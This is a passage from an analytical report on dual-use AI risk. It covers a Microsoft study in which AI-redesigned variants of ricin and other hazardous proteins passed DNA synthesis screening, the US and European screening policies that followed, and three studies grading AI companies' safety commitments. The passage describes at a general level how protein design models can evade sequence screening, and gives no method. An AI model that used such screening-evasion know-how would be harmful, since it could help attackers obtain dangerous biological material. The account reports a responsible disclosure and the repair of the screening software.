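Microsoft researchers found a different weakness in October 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and protein design. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked with the biochemist David Baker to redesign ricin using AI. Screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats. A biological design model can change much of a protein's sequence in a way meant to preserve its function, so the software may no longer recognise it. The Tech (2025) reports that almost all the potentially harmful sequences passed screening at four synthesis companies.

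The researchers showed their findings to Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, who advised against distributing them. The researchers worked privately with synthesis companies and screening specialists to reproduce the problem and repair the software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the discovery. Screening companies had distributed their fixes by then, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

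The full study covered more than 75,000 AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the repaired software caught many more of them but still missed a small fraction. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the proteins or show that the designs would be dangerous, so the number of variants that evaded screening overstates the number of usable weapons.

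They also withheld the most sensitive data and code from the published paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, reviews requests from researchers who want to see them. This lets other scientists check the work without making public a set of designs that had passed the old screening.

This is one of the clearest examples of good follow-through on dual-use risk, even though no earlier promise seems to have required it. The people who found the flaw told those who could fix it, waited for the fix, and then published enough for others to judge the result. Two years is a long wait, but an earlier announcement would have revealed the flaw before suppliers could fix it. Many suppliers use the same few screening programs, so one fix could protect several companies, though not those that don't screen or don't install updates.

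The repair will need repeating as design models improve. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre identified a harder problem, which is predicting whether a new protein will be dangerous when it isn't based on a known one. Companies can't solve this by comparing sequences, even if they keep updating their lists.

### From voluntary guidance to conditions of funding

The US government first recommended standards to suppliers. It later used research grants to influence what scientists buy, as the NIH had done after Asilomar.

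| US measure | Whom it binds | Shortest sequence to screen | Who checks the suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 2010 | Nobody | 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) | Nobody |
| Framework, 2024 | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, through what they buy | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | Mostly the suppliers themselves |
| National policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, through what they buy | 50 nucleotides | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

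In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but the current policy did not replace it until 18 months later. In early October 2026, the 2024 framework was about to start requiring companies to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble a listed threat. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. Even suppliers that wanted to comply would have struggled to know what was expected.

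The White House issued the new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use a screening system that NIST has verified. NIST will also run red-team tests on both the screening systems and the suppliers. A researcher who violates the policy could immediately lose funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

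Under these terms, a supplier can no longer qualify once and then avoid further testing, which was the worst weakness of the IGSC's protocol. The policy also makes the federal government the kind of large, insistent buyer that Maurer describes. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars in grants has good reason to police its laboratories' purchases.

Esvelt welcomed the policy but pointed out that it does not cover sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides or researchers without federal funding, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised the problem of benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. But laboratories can keep using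 their older machines, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

NIST may also lack the money to do its part. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time with uncertain funding. If NIST can't afford frequent tests, the new system could resemble the old voluntary one.

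Rules in Europe were less developed. In October 2024, the British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and their customers. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed screening duties as part of a European Biotech Act. These would apply to suppliers directly, whoever pays for the research, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve them first. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread screening to other countries, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. This is plausible for a supplier with many American university customers, but not for one that sells mainly to private firms in its own country.

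### Suppliers outside the standard

Voluntary screening works best when few suppliers remain outside it, and many still do. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This target is much more demanding than 80% of capacity, because a company with ten employees counts as much as one with a thousand. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, where American funding conditions have little direct effect.

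Companies that screen voluntarily have a commercial reason to want a law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. It also reports that, according to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. A law would make both kinds of firm pay for screening. It might also favour large suppliers, which can spread the cost of software and staff over more orders.

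Leaders of AI companies also support a law. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports on an open letter, published on 3 June 2026, that called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. ChinaTalk lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis among its supporters. Their support is sensible, because DNA screening can stop an attacker whichever AI model they used, including an open one with no safeguards. But synthesis companies would bear most of the cost, so the letter is weak evidence of how much AI developers would give up to reduce the same risk in their own products.

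A bipartisan Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen its orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A separate House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and was still in committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants legislators to combine the House and Senate proposals into one law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

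## Studies that score companies on their commitments

Outsiders can't check whether an AI developer consulted independent experts or kept its model's weights secure as directly as the MIT team tested DNA suppliers by placing orders. Three research groups have scored AI developers, mostly from documents the companies publish. The groups broadly agree on which companies lead, but they turned promises into scores in different ways, and the scores are not a record of what the companies did.

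### Scoring the White House signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024, including Apple, which joined that July. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company red-teams its own models, and gave each company one point or none on each. Two of the four researchers first made all 480 judgements independently and agreed on about three-quarters of them. All four then settled the rest.

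Companies earned points only for what outsiders could verify from public sources. The indicator for insider threats shows how silence became a zero:

1. In 2023 the companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" as part of protecting their models' weights.
2. The researchers looked for public evidence that each company ran such a programme for its models or AI services.
3. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme, so Anthropic got the point. The researchers found no evidence for OpenAI and gave it zero. Nvidia also got zero, because it offered related services to its clients but did not clearly disclose that it used them itself.
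4. Each zero took about 3.3 percentage points off a company's total.

OpenAI may well have watched for insider theft without announcing it. On the five-way scale, its promise would rate as "cannot be verified", whereas a zero doesn't distinguish undisclosed monitoring from a broken promise. The zero is still fair as a measure of disclosure. Anthropic earned its point just by acknowledging that a programme existed, which would hardly help a thief, so a company with a similar programme could have done the same with little risk.

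OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 52% in the published abstract and 53% in another version of the paper. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

That last average depends heavily on how Palantir is scored. In one version's table, the researchers gave Palantir full marks for protecting weights because they did not know it to be a frontier developer, which raises the average from 17% to 23%. The same kind of rule explains much of the 92% average for watermarking and tracing AI-made content. Anthropic, for example, got full marks by default because it made no audio or image models.

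The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. This is plausible, because the first group included most of the leading model developers, while the second included companies such as Adobe and Palantir, whose main business wasn't developing models. But Inflection, which was in the first group, scored only 37%, the same as Stability AI in the second.

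The total scores are a poor guide to dual-use risk because every indicator counts equally. A company could score as much for offering AI courses to students and workers as for publishing its safety evaluations. Only five companies got the point for publishing their evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all the risks listed in the commitments.

Some individual points are also debatable. The researchers recorded no relevant evidence that Amazon used external red-teaming, yet elsewhere in their scoring they cite an Amazon report that mentions it. That mention might not have been enough, since the researchers required a description of what the outside team did. But Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the same point by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge in 2023, which reveals little about the models they offered at the end of 2024.

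### Scoring the safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, graded the 12 written frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. A commitment worded "we will" scored higher than one worded "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the results for four areas of risk management.

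Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution, though readers can check the published reasons for every score.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation that have had decades to develop their rules. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a typical company could improve its policy a great deal by adopting its competitors' best provisions.

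| Area | Median score | Score with every best existing provision |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies scored lowest on explaining how they would look for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed; none scored above 10%. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a defined limit, outsiders can't tell whether a company accepted more risk in order to release a dual-use model. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and most gave no senior executive specific responsibility for risk.

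SaferAI checked whether a company's policy describes a process, not whether the process would work, so a company can score well without good safeguards. The score for Anthropic is also out of date, because SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the general duty to pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of evidence. Its July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability evaluations to whistleblower protection. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies. Seven outside researchers and governance specialists then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall grade.

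Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, so they could give a trivial one little weight, which Wang and colleagues' equal-point scoring doesn't allow. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can see the evidence but not how a reviewer got from it to a C.

Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades make some small differences in score look large. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, OpenAI scored 2.28, which is 0.02 short of a C+, though one passage of the report gives it a C+. xAI scored 0.65, which is 0.05 short of a D-.

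Risk assessment is the area closest to dual-use risk, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in it. The reviewers found that no company had run trials with people to measure uplift from the flagship models under review, although OpenAI and Anthropic had run such trials on earlier models in 2025. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how outside tests related to internal use, so OpenAI's rivals may share this weakness.

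The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding, which matches the changes in the companies' published frameworks. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, a B-, and its overall grade was the same as in December 2025, before it dropped the general duty to pause. The grades compare a company with a standard and with its peers, so a company that weakens a promise can keep the highest grade if its policy is still more detailed than the others'.

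Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This description of the policies is too broad, since OpenAI's competitor clause, for example, still limits when the company can relax a requirement. But he is right that several companies no longer promise to hold back regardless of what their competitors do.

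### Whether the index is fair

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and low grades help its case. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed weak results in the previous edition on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly disputed how OpenAI interpreted its own framework. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but people who already think the industry is reckless may grade harshly. Harsh grading is more likely to lower every company's grade than to change how the companies rank.

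There is little sign of favouritism towards the institute's supporters. Elon Musk supported the institute early on, but his company xAI failed its assessment (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). When the newspaper asked xAI about the December edition, the company replied "Legacy media lies" in what seemed to be an automatic message.

Two of the indicators are harder to defend. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Answering a survey helps outsiders, but a company can oppose a ban and still test its models carefully. These are two of 37 indicators, so they probably didn't decide many grades.

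Mistral, which came last in its first appearance, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping customers from removing safeguards through further training, which a developer can hardly do once it has published the weights. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models and scored higher. Mistral also promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, which it could have done while releasing open models. Tegmark said the institute had contacted the company about the survey "many, many times" and got no answer.

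### Disclosure, policy and conduct

The scores can measure how much a company discloses, how good its written policy is, and how it behaves. Wang and colleagues mainly measured disclosure, and SaferAI measured written policy. The Future of Life Institute combined both with some evidence of behavior, such as safety benchmark results and known incidents. The table shows the results for five companies.

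| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in every column. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the studies aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on its evidence. All three groups also relied heavily on what companies publish, so a company that has a large policy team and publishes often will tend to do well in all three studies.

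xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 shows how far the three measures can diverge. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, which would earn credit for policy. It then released the model without a system card, a failure of disclosure, though it had reportedly run the evaluations, so part of its conduct was better than the launch suggested.

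The case also shows how grading a policy at a single date can mislead. When xAI launched Grok 4, it had only a draft framework, which contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded them, according to an analysis that Stelling and colleagues cite. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. Someone who read only that version would see that the policy was vague, but not that xAI had already released a model that exceeded the draft thresholds.

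Readers can easily mistake a policy score for a measure of conduct. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), about an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, said that a score of 100% meant a company had implemented its safeguards in an exemplary way. SaferAI's scale contributes to this confusion by describing the top score as exemplary implementation, even though the researchers only read the documents.

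None of the three studies checks for each release whether the company did what it had promised before that launch. An assessor could do part of this from public records. For example, the launch date of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the publication date of its report show that Google published the report about three weeks late. An indicator based only on whether a company publishes such reports would give Google the same full point as a company that published on launch day.

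Other promises can't be checked without inside access. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Epoch's survey of biological models also depended on what developers had documented. A company can't improve its result on SecureBio's BioTIER test by rewriting a policy, but the test covers only refusals.

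### Grades and founding statements

If early concern about AI made companies more careful, companies whose founders voiced that concern should get better grades. Four of the nine companies had such founders, but Meta began as a social network and made no such statement. The table shows which companies' founders voiced concern, alongside the grades from two editions of the index.

| Company | Founders warned about AI | Place in December 2025 | Place in July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 |
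|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 1 | 1 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2 | 2 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 3 | 3 | C |
| Meta | No | 6 | 4 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Unclear | 5 | 5 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Unclear | 8 | 6 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | 4 | 7 | F |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | 7 | 8 | F |
| Mistral | Unclear | Not included | 9 | F |

In December, the four companies whose founders had warned about AI held the top four of eight places. A random ranking would put those four in the top half only one time in 70. By July the pattern no longer held, with xAI seventh and Meta fourth. The founding statements had not changed in those seven months, so something else must have changed the grades.

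Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and run more tests. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, and the reviewers found large gaps in its evaluations. They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images, including of minors. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of xAI's fall.

Founders' concerns may still partly explain the three leaders' scores, but nine companies are too few to separate this from other explanations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have large budgets, many safety researchers and years of experience with the most capable models. In Wang and colleagues' study, members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members included Microsoft and Amazon, which were established businesses long before concerns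 about large language models arose. Money and experience could explain the members' higher average at least as well as their founders' beliefs could.

Three of the nine companies are Chinese and may put more effort into following their government's rules than into publishing voluntary policies. The institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, but it can't show how the same companies would have behaved in California.

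The comparison is also partly circular, because the index gives companies credit when their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A company whose founders did so from the start, and whose leaders still do, gets a better grade partly for the same kind of statement that is supposed to explain the grade. A proper test would need many companies of similar size, age and legal setting, and a measure of conduct that didn't reward warnings. Meta and xAI rule out only the simplest version of the idea, that a company whose founders warned about AI will always do better than one whose founders did not.
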